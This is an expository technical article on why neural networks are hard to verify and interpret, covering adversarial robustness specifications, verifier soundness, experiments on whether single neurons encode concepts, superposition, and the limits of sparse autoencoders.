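# Why neural networks are hard to analyse formally: uninterpretable neurons, adversarial examples and the limits of verification

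## Networks, units and what a formal analysis has to establish

An artificial neural network is a function made up of many simple arithmetic steps. A training algorithm sets its constants, called weights, by adjusting them on example data. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs mathematically, so that the result holds for every input in a stated range. As early as 1949, Alan Turing proved that a short routine always stops and returns the factorial of its input. But according to Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), almost nothing connected verification with neural network research until shortly before the book was written. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on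 a yearly contest between verification programs.

### A classifier as a chain of layers

Most of the networks in this literature are feed-forward classifiers. Numbers enter at one end, pass through a fixed series of layers without looping back, and leave as one score per class. For a greyscale image the input is a list $x$ of pixel brightnesses, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical layer takes the list $h$ from the layer before it and returns

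$$h' = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a list of added constants, called biases. ReLU (rectified linear unit) acts on each entry separately. It leaves positive numbers unchanged, in which case the unit is "active", and replaces negative numbers with 0, in which case it is "inactive". Without a nonlinear step like this, a deep network would gain nothing from its depth, because a chain of linear maps is itself a linear map.

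A unit, or neuron, is one entry of a layer's output, a single number computed from the previous layer. For an input $x$, the values of all the units in a chosen layer form that layer's activation vector, $\phi(x)$.

The final layer usually leaves out the ReLU and produces scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

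For example, softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It preserves the order of the scores, so the predicted class is the one with the largest score, and a proof about the predicted class can leave out the exponentials.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to read in full. It has two inputs, three hidden units and one output, and it computes the larger of the two inputs:

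$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

The last two terms sum to $x_2$, and the first adds the amount, if any, by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$. For the input (5, 3), the hidden units take the values 2, 3 and 0, and the output is 5.

Image classifiers are larger networks of the same kind. Researchers have tried most of the ideas below on three public datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with 60,000 images for training. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs at ordinary resolution, which networks commonly sort into 1,000 categories.

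### Hidden units and output units

The layers between the input and the scores are called hidden layers. Each score is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, plus a constant.

The training algorithm compares the output probabilities with the correct label and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The output unit for "7" stands for 7 because the people who set up the training assigned it to that class, and swapping it with the output unit for 3 would make the network confuse 3s with 7s. Nobody assigns a meaning to a hidden unit, which ends up with whatever weights helped reduce the error. Even the order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes.

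Researchers had hoped to find recognisable concepts in single hidden units by collecting the images that give a unit its highest values. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned this practice in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, arguing that a single unit in the last hidden layer carries no more meaning than a random weighted combination of that layer's units. Their criticism does not apply to the output units, whose meaning is fixed from the start.

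### Small changes to an input

The same paper also claimed that an imperceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues called the altered input an adversarial example. About a year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed adversarial examples mainly to networks' nearly linear behaviour on inputs with very many dimensions, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014; conference paper 2015).

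We make "small" precise by writing the altered image as $x + r$ and measuring the perturbation $r$ with a norm. The max norm, $\|r\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any one pixel. The Euclidean norm, $\|r\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. We write ε for the largest perturbation allowed in the chosen norm. A value of ε means little unless the norm is also given. For example, changing each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a perturbation with max norm 0.1 but Euclidean norm $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$.

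Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason to care about the max norm in particular. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to a perturbation that is smaller than this in every pixel. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) notes that the distance between two inputs should ideally reflect how similar they look to a person, and that in practice researchers use norms like these as an approximation.

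### What a verifier has to show

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the verification problem in one line. For a network $f$, a set $\mathcal{X}$ of inputs and a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of acceptable outputs, show that

$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

The condition on the inputs is the precondition and the condition on the outputs is the postcondition. Together they make up the specification. The commonest specification is local robustness: every input within ε of a given input $x_0$ receives the same class as $x_0$. In that case

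$$\mathcal{X} = \{x : \|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad \mathcal{Y} = \{y : y_c > y_j \text{ for all } j \ne c\},$$

where $c$ is the class of $x_0$ and $y_j$ is the score for class $j$.

A verifier is a program that looks for a proof of such a statement or for a counterexample, meaning an input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output lies outside $\mathcal{Y}$. For local robustness around a correctly classified image, a counterexample is exactly an adversarial example. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once (leaving rounding errors aside), but confirming a claimed proof requires checking the reasoning behind it.

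A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Either quality is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "proved" is complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives much the same definitions but notes that usage varies somewhat. Liu and colleagues count a false report of a violation as a failure of completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats a bogus counterexample as a failure of soundness. This difference matters more for comparing tools than for understanding the basic idea.

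Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed. They compute a set that is certain to contain every possible output but may also include outputs the network cannot produce. If this set fits inside $\mathcal{Y}$, the property holds. If it doesn't, the points outside $\mathcal{Y}$ may be artefacts of the approximation, so the result is "unknown".

Ladner and colleagues describe how the yearly contest scores these outcomes. Each problem consists of a specification, a network and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

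### Testing against proof

The usual way to evaluate a network is to run it on a large set of examples and count the errors. This checks only individual inputs, while a proof covers a whole set of them, including those that nobody thought to try.

Bollig's lecture notes illustrate the difference by pairing the network for the maximum with a second one of the same shape but with less orderly weights, such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03. Bollig remarks that it is less clear what the second network computes. For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. Anyone who ran only these tests would guess that it also computes the maximum, with an error of about 0.2 at worst.

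The guess is wrong, because the same weights give 107.9 for the input (100, 0). The second hidden unit was active in all three tests, but for this input its value before the ReLU is −10. The ReLU replaces that value with 0, so the output loses a contribution of −8.4 that would have cancelled nearly all of the error.

Now take all the inputs with $0 \le x_1 \le x_2 \le 100$, which form a triangle. Throughout this triangle the ReLUs pass on the first two hidden values and return 0 for the third, so the network reduces to a single linear formula:

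$$f(x_1, x_2) = -0.0048\,x_1 + 0.9972\,x_2 + 0.07.$$

In this triangle the true maximum is $x_2$, so the error is $-0.0048\,x_1 - 0.0028\,x_2 + 0.07$. A linear expression on a triangle takes its extreme values at the corners, where the error is 0.07, −0.21 and −0.69. The network therefore stays within 0.7 of the maximum at every point of the triangle, which test runs could not have established because the triangle contains infinitely many points.

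Testing can, however, prove a function correct if it has only finitely many possible inputs and a tester tries them all. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* attributes this exception to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who is better known for insisting that tests never show a program to be free of bugs. Digital images are also finite in number, but there are too many to test. An MNIST-sized image with 256 brightness levels has about $10^{1888}$ possible versions. Even if each pixel of a given image can only stay the same or move one level up or down, there are about $10^{374}$ versions.

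Testing still has one large advantage over verification, which is that it takes less computation. Huang and colleagues found that testing was practical for the leading networks of the time, while verifiers either could handle only small networks or gave approximate answers.

### Hand-written programs and trained networks

A hand-written program is written to be understood by people: its variables have names, its functions have particular jobs, and the programmer meant something by each line. The essay *Software 2.0* contrasts such code, in which a programmer writes explicit instructions, with the weights of a neural network, which are too numerous for anyone to write. Bollig argues in favour of formal methods that a network still performs a precise sequence of operations, so in principle one can verify it as one verifies a program. However, the network includes no record of what those operations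 are for.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled binary, the machine-level form of a program, which an engineer has to reverse engineer to understand. The comparison is apt, but perhaps makes networks seem a little easier to understand than they are, because most binaries were compiled from source code that a person wrote and understood, while a network's weights are produced by training without any such code to recover.

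Turing's 1949 proof that a factorial routine was correct illustrates what a formal analysis needs. As Albarghouthi describes it, Turing broke the routine into single instructions, proved a lemma about each and then combined the lemmas. For this he needed parts whose role he understood, a definition of the factorial to check the routine against, and an argument short enough to finish. All three are hard to obtain for a neural network.

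A proof about a network's inputs and outputs does not require knowing what its parts mean. The argument about the triangle, for example, did not depend on what the hidden units represented. But nobody can state what a component ought to do, or prove a useful lemma about its role, without knowing what it represents. If Szegedy and colleagues are right about single units, the most obvious way to divide a network into components, unit by unit, is the wrong one.

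A formal analysis also needs a precisely defined property to prove. Turing could compare his routine with the mathematical definition of the factorial. No such definition exists for recognising a cat, and Bollig suspects that people would hardly need the network if they could write one down. Researchers instead prove narrower properties, such as local robustness, but a network that satisfies these may still misidentify cats.

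The last requirement is a procedure that settles the question in a reasonable time. The obvious candidate for ReLU networks is to repeat the argument about the triangle for every combination of active and inactive units, since the network is linear within each. Three hidden units allow at most 8 combinations. Three hundred allow up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, and networks that classify photographs have many thousands of units. A usable verifier has to handle nearly all of these combinations without examining them one by one.

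## Whether single neurons in the last hidden layer stand for concepts

Before neural networks became the main method of image recognition, programmers chose by hand what a vision system measured, such as a histogram of the colours in a picture. An engineer could tell what each measurement meant. Researchers later tried to interpret hidden units in the same way, by looking at the images that gave a unit its highest values. If most of these images showed white flowers, they considered the unit a detector of white flowers.

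This practice assumes that a layer's units are better to inspect than any other set of numbers computed from that layer. Szegedy and colleagues tested this assumption.

### The experiment with random directions

Let $\mathcal{I}$ be a set of images left out of the training data, and let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The inner product $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$ is then simply the value of unit $i$ for the image $x$. The established practice was to inspect the images that attain, or nearly attain, the maximum:

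$$x' = \underset{x \in \mathcal{I}}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle.$$

Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a vector $v$ of random weights:

$$x' = \underset{x \in \mathcal{I}}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(x), v \rangle.$$

A vector like $v$ defines a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A single unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. Suppose a layer has three units, with values 2, 0 and 5 for some image. Then $e_3 = (0, 0, 1)$ gives 5, the value of the third unit, and $v = (0.5, -0.5, 0.7)$ gives $1 + 0 + 3.5 = 4.5$.

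They made this comparison on a convolutional network for MNIST digits and on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. For each network they printed rows of top images, some for single units and some for random directions. All the rows looked coherent. For example, one MNIST unit seemed to respond to a round stroke at the bottom of the digit, and one random direction to a round stroke at the top.

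Szegedy and colleagues argued that inspecting single units makes sense only if units are more useful for finding meaning than other directions in the layer's space of activation vectors. If they were, the images that activate a unit most strongly should have more in common than the top images for a random direction. But the top images for random directions had just as much in common, so they concluded that the units are not special and that most of the meaning lies in the space as a whole. They saw a parallel in the word vectors of Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Directions in the space of word vectors capture analogies and other relations between words, but the separate entries are unlikely to carry meaning, because rotating all the vectors together makes no real difference.

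This argument is weak because it assumes that top images would reveal any difference that existed. The abstract mentions several methods of analysing units, but the experiment uses only top images and relies on the authors' own reading of the rows. They report no blind raters, no score for how coherent a row is, and no rows of randomly chosen images for comparison.

In the MNIST examples, one row of images for a single unit and one for a random direction both consist almost entirely of 2s. The unit's caption describes a round upper stroke or a straight lower one, and the random direction's caption describes a loop at the lower left. Most handwritten 2s have a round top and a straight base, and many also have the loop, so either caption would fit either row.

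Szegedy and colleagues argued that hidden units mean no more than random directions do. This is easily confused with two other claims. One is that units mean nothing, which the experiment does not support at all, since the top images for single units looked meaningful too. The other is that top images cannot be used to test whether units mean more than random directions. If top images look coherent for almost any direction, the experiment would have given the same result even with highly meaningful units, so it is evidence about the method rather than the units.

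The statistician Cosma Shalizi made a related objection in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), his slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. People are very good at finding themes that link unrelated things. He cited an experiment by Zhu, Rogers and Gibson in which people given lists of random words suggested links such as "related to motel service". If people do the same with images, coherent rows are weak evidence that units mean something, and equally weak evidence that random directions mean as much. Shalizi asked how much meaning people would read into a random collection of images of the same size. Ryan Tibshirani, who was in the audience, wondered whether the images for single units might be more prototypical than those for random directions. A search for shared themes could easily miss that difference.

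### A blind comparison on sentences

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a version of the control that Shalizi had asked for, though on text. BERT is a 2018 language model that represents each piece of a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They took BERT's final-layer list for a marker at the start of the sentence, which researchers commonly use as a summary of the whole sentence.

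The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through the model, taken from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. Two annotators then read each set of ten sentences and noted any property the sentences shared. A set held either the ten sentences with the highest values for a single unit, the ten with the highest values along a random direction, or ten chosen at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or a random draw.

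| How the ten sentences were selected | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a single unit | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random draw | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

Shalizi was right that people find themes in random collections. In 15 of the 29 random draws, at least one annotator saw a pattern. But annotators agreed far more often on the top sentences, so imagination alone does not explain the patterns. It probably doesn't explain the patterns in the 2013 paper's rows of digits and photographs either, although a result about sentences applies only loosely to images.

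Single units did no better than random directions. But the samples are small, and these numbers are compatible with a true difference of 15 percentage points in either direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that even a random direction picks out sentences with something in common because BERT gives similar sentences similar activation vectors. The sentences furthest out in any direction would then tend to be neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a topic or a style. To check this, they compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each of these to its nearest neighbours. They scored the overlap between the two sets of distances from 0 to 1, and the score averaged 0.026 when the annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 when they had not. Both scores are very low, so this is better evidence that clustering contributes to the patterns than that it accounts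 for most of them.

A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. One Quora question about the lyrics of a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten sentences for 56 units. Leaving out the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences did not remove the effect.

The patterns also differed between collections. For unit 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Someone who looked at only one collection would have formed a clear but wrong account of the unit. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four collections.

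BERT's units still carry some meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted the sentences into five groups by a unit's value and tracked how often particular words occurred in each group. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of the pairs of word and unit, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The pattern appeared in all four collections for 1.9% of the pairs. This is well above what chance would produce across four collections, and it suggests that some units keep their association with a word across different kinds of text.

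### Counting concept detectors

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) also gets round the problem, by comparing hidden units with a fixed list of concepts instead of asking people whether images look alike. It uses images in which annotators marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears. The concepts include colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes.

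The method works on convolutional layers. A unit in such a layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it produces a map of values instead of a single number. For each unit $k$, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that its values exceed at only 0.5% of positions over the whole collection. They enlarged the map to the size of the image and marked the region $M_k(x)$ where the values passed the threshold. Then they compared this region with $L_c(x)$, the region that the annotators had marked for concept $c$:

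$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counted as a detector of a concept if the ratio exceeded 0.04. This threshold is generous, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass it if they share only 8 pixels ($8/192 = 0.042$). Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold altered how many detectors they found but not how the networks ranked.

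They used this count to test the claim of Szegedy and colleagues on the fifth and last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. They multiplied the output of the layer's 256 units by a random rotation matrix $Q$, which replaces each unit with a random direction while keeping all lengths and angles the same. If concepts turned up equally often in every direction, the rotation would change which concepts had detectors but not how many. Instead, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations in the same direction caused smaller losses.

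The rotation destroys no information. If $g$ is the rest of the network and $f(x)$ is the output of the layer, then a network that first undoes the rotation, $g'(r) = g(Q^{\mathsf T} r)$, gives exactly the same outputs as before. To test whether training could also cope with a rotated layer, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, retrained the layers above it from scratch and reached an accuracy of 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. A layer can therefore be just as useful for classification with far fewer recognisable units. They repeated the concept count ten times on each of two networks, one for 365 kinds of scene and one for ImageNet, and rotation lowered the count in both.

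A direction can have convincing top images and still be a poor detector. In one example, the random direction in the rotated layer that best matched the concept "head" had top images that looked highly consistent, but it overlapped less with the marked heads across the whole collection than the best single unit did.

A unit that responds to something missing from the list scores badly in this count, even if its meaning is clear. The list also contains concepts that people have words for, which a network need not use. But these limits apply to both units and random directions, so they do not easily explain why units did so much better.

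### Why the unit axes might be special

There is also a mathematical reason to expect units to differ from other directions. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU turns $z = (1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we rotate $z$ by 45 degrees first, we get about $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$.

In a linear network, by contrast, we could rotate any hidden layer and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, so individual units would have no special status. This weakens the parallel with word vectors, because Mikolov's models had no elementwise nonlinearity in their hidden layer. It also suggests that BERT was a poor place to look for special units, because the last steps in each of its layers add vectors and rescale the sum, without applying an elementwise nonlinearity to the result.

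Researchers call the set of directions that an operation singles out in this way a privileged basis. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether activation vectors gather around these directions. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a middle layer, on MNIST and CIFAR images. Unusually, their nonlinearity acted along a chosen set of directions that seldom coincided with the units, so Bird could tell whether training favours the units themselves or whatever directions the nonlinearity acts on.

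To find out, Bird swept a cone, the "spotlight", through the planes spanned by pairs of these directions and recorded the share of activation vectors inside it. In the main example, the cone reached about 26 degrees to either side. The share was low at every angle before training, but afterwards it rose whenever the cone pointed along one of the directions on which the nonlinearity acted. Sweeping the cone through the unit axes of the same network gave almost no signal.

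Bird changed only the nonlinearity and the alignment changed with it, which is good evidence that the nonlinearity causes the alignment, at least in small autoencoders. This implies that units in ordinary networks are special because the nonlinearity acts on them one at a time. Each unit need not represent a concept, however, since vectors can cluster around an axis for reasons unrelated to any recognisable meaning. Bird found directions in a CIFAR network that appeared to respond to sky and water, to vehicles and to eyes, but these were hand-picked cases with subjective labels, and other directions showed no such variation between classes.

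Other training choices can weaken the alignment. One is batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values in each layer. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that an AlexNet trained with it had far fewer recognisable units than one trained without it, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against about 50.0%). They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer away from the axes of its individual units.

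### Deleting units

A unit could match a concept without the network making any use of it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, therefore asked whether the units that look most meaningful are also the ones a network depends on. They measured how strongly each unit favours one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

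Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average value for the class where that average is highest, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for pictures of ships and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then deleted units by fixing their values at 0 and measured how much worse the network performed.

A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much harm deleting it did. In a network for MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095. In one for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units, or on the inputs that excite a unit most, may be misleading.

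Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that a unit's importance should be measured by accuracy on individual categories rather than overall accuracy. One unit in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes responds to beds. Deleting it lowered accuracy over all 365 categories only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. For more than half of the units in that layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category.

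Zhou and colleagues found that deleting a single unit did more damage to particular categories than deleting a random direction, both in AlexNet and in the last convolutional stage of ResNet18, a newer and deeper network. They deleted a random direction by rotating the layer, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating back. The comparison matters because, with 365 categories, the worst-hit one will look bad to some extent by chance.

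The bed unit is also an example of how a unit with a clear meaning can score low on class selectivity. Beds appear in bedrooms, hostels and hotel rooms, so a good bed detector does not strongly favour any one of these classes. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for classes and that their results might not extend to other features. Even for single classes, selectivity may be only loosely related to damage. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22 between selectivity and the largest loss for any class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many others were unimportant.

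Deletion also cannot show whether a network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, make this point about all the earlier deletion studies and suggest that relying on deletion could explain their conflicting results. They instead penalised class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), this showed that networks do not need class-selective units, and that such units can sometimes make a network worse. This fits the rotation experiment well, since training often produces units with recognisable meanings, but a network can do the same job without them.

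### How far the evidence reaches the last hidden layer

The bed unit and the concept counts show that some hidden units have meaning. Units in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet also mean more than random directions do, since they matched marked concepts better and did better in the deletion tests.

However, AlexNet has two more hidden layers between that layer and the scores. The last has 4,096 units, and neither produces a map that could be compared with marked regions of an image. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2019) reports high class selectivity in the layer just before the classifier, and Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity increases with depth. But this close to the output, images of the same class probably have similar activation vectors, so many random directions might be selective too. A fair test would have to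 measure the selectivity of both single neurons and random directions.

The ResNet18 result comes closer to testing the last hidden layer. Each of the network's scores is a weighted sum of the averages of the last convolutional maps, so those averages are effectively its last hidden layer. Units there mattered more to particular categories than random directions did. This counts against the 2013 claim for one modern design, though only by the deletion measure. The blind comparison gives the claim some support for BERT's sentence summaries, but it relied on top sentences, which is the method in doubt.

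The claim about method has the widest support of the three. Top examples looked coherent for random directions in the MNIST network, AlexNet and BERT, and in BERT the apparent meaning of a unit changed from one collection of sentences to another. Top examples can still suggest what a unit responds to, but this needs to be checked against other data, labelled concepts or the effects of deleting the unit.

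None of these experiments rules out meaningful directions that are neither single units nor random. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that rotating a set of perfectly separate features away from the unit axes is enough to make the units polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. A researcher who knew the rotation could undo it, but in practice nobody knows it. A layer may also store more features than it has units. This is called superposition, and it is the main reason researchers now search for directions with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

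## Features as directions, and the difficulty of recovering them

Suppose a layer has $m$ units and represents $d$ features, where a feature is a property of the input, such as "written in French". Let $f_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ for a given input, or 0 if the input lacks it. In the model that Shi and colleagues use throughout their survey, the activation vector $h$ (earlier written $\phi(x)$) is a weighted sum of directions:

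$$h = Wf = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d.$$

Each column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction for one feature. $W$ describes what the layer represents and is different from the matrix of trained weights that produces the layer. If the directions have length 1, the simplest way to read feature $i$ from $h$ is the inner product $\langle w_i, h \rangle$.

### Two causes of polysemantic units

Suppose a layer with two units represents two features along the directions $w_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $w_2 = (-0.71, 0.71)$, so that its activation is $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2$. Each feature changes both units, so both units look polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular, so $\langle w_1, h \rangle$ returns $f_1$ whatever the value of $f_2$. The layer therefore keeps the features separate, but along directions that don't match its individual units.

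Superposition is a different cause. A space with $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if a layer has more features than units, some feature directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up part of any feature that overlaps with it, which is called interference. Shi and colleagues say that features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

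For example, we can fit three features into two units by placing their directions 120 degrees apart: $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $w_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The inner product of any two is −0.5.

| Features $f$ | Activation vector $h$ | Inner products with $w_1, w_2, w_3$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
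| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one feature present, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. With two, the readout recovers the right features at half their strength. With all three, the activation vector is the same as for an input with no features, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart. The arrangement works well only if features are sparse, meaning few are present at once.

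A linear readout cannot exploit sparsity in this way. Suppose a single unit stores two features as $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature independently equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recover the two features exactly unless both are present. If $p = 0.01$, both are present in about one input in 10,000, which leaves about 1% of each feature's variance unexplained. The best linear readout leaves 50% unexplained whatever the value of $p$, because $f_2$ contributes as much variance to $h$ as $f_1$ does. A linear test can therefore miss a feature that the layer represents almost perfectly.

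### What a sparse autoencoder claims

We chose $W$ in these examples. In a trained network, nobody knows the directions, the strengths or even the number of features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to estimate them from a large collection of activation vectors. It computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

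and training adjusts its weights to minimise the average of

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing $h$. The second penalizes every active entry of $z$, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them at a time. These entries are called latents, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form a dictionary of directions, one per latent. Some newer designs drop the second penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

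The dictionary is usually much larger than the layer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. About 160 latents were active at a time in their main comparison. They trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens (pieces of words).

Researchers interpret each dictionary column as an approximation of one of the network's own directions $w_i$, and its latent as the strength $f_i$. Training tests only whether a few columns at a time add up to something close to $h$, and many different dictionaries might pass that test.

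Korznikov and colleagues checked this on artificial vectors whose component directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each vector from about 20 of them. Two such directions typically have a cosine (the inner product, for vectors of length 1) of magnitude about 0.1. Each overlap is small, but with 20 features present, the combined interference on any one readout is roughly $\sqrt{20} \times 0.1 \approx 0.4$.

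Researchers gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct level of sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary column had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as is closer to the case in real networks, explained variance was about 71%. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

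The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real features, but this made the problem simpler. An autoencoder that fails on it gives little reason for confidence that it would recover real features, and good reconstruction evidently does not guarantee that it has found the right directions.

### Splitting, absorption and the remainder

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several more specific ones. These may be finer features that the network really has, or the training objective may reward splitting. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two clusters. A dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the combined objective than the best dictionary with two, over a wide range of values of $\lambda$. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the same researchers found a two-valued property spread over at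 least ten latents, which were active on small, mostly separate groups of prompts with no obvious meaning.

Absorption causes a latent that otherwise looks correct to miss some inputs that have its feature. Suppose feature 1 is "begins with S" and feature 2 is "is the word *short*", with perpendicular directions and strength 1. Feature 2 never occurs without feature 1. A dictionary with columns $w_1$ and $w_2$ uses two active latents for "short", for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary with columns $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$ uses only the second latent, for a penalty of $\lambda$, and reconstructs everything equally well. The second dictionary therefore has the lower loss, but its latent for "begins with S" does not activate on "short".

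Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B, according to Shi and colleagues. One latent agreed well with a supervised detector of words beginning with S (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect) but did not respond to "short". A latent specific to that word responded instead. Deleting this second latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while deleting any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. This is strong evidence, but only about one latent in one dictionary. It also shows why a latent's top examples can mislead, since they may all begin with S without including any of the S words that the latent misses.

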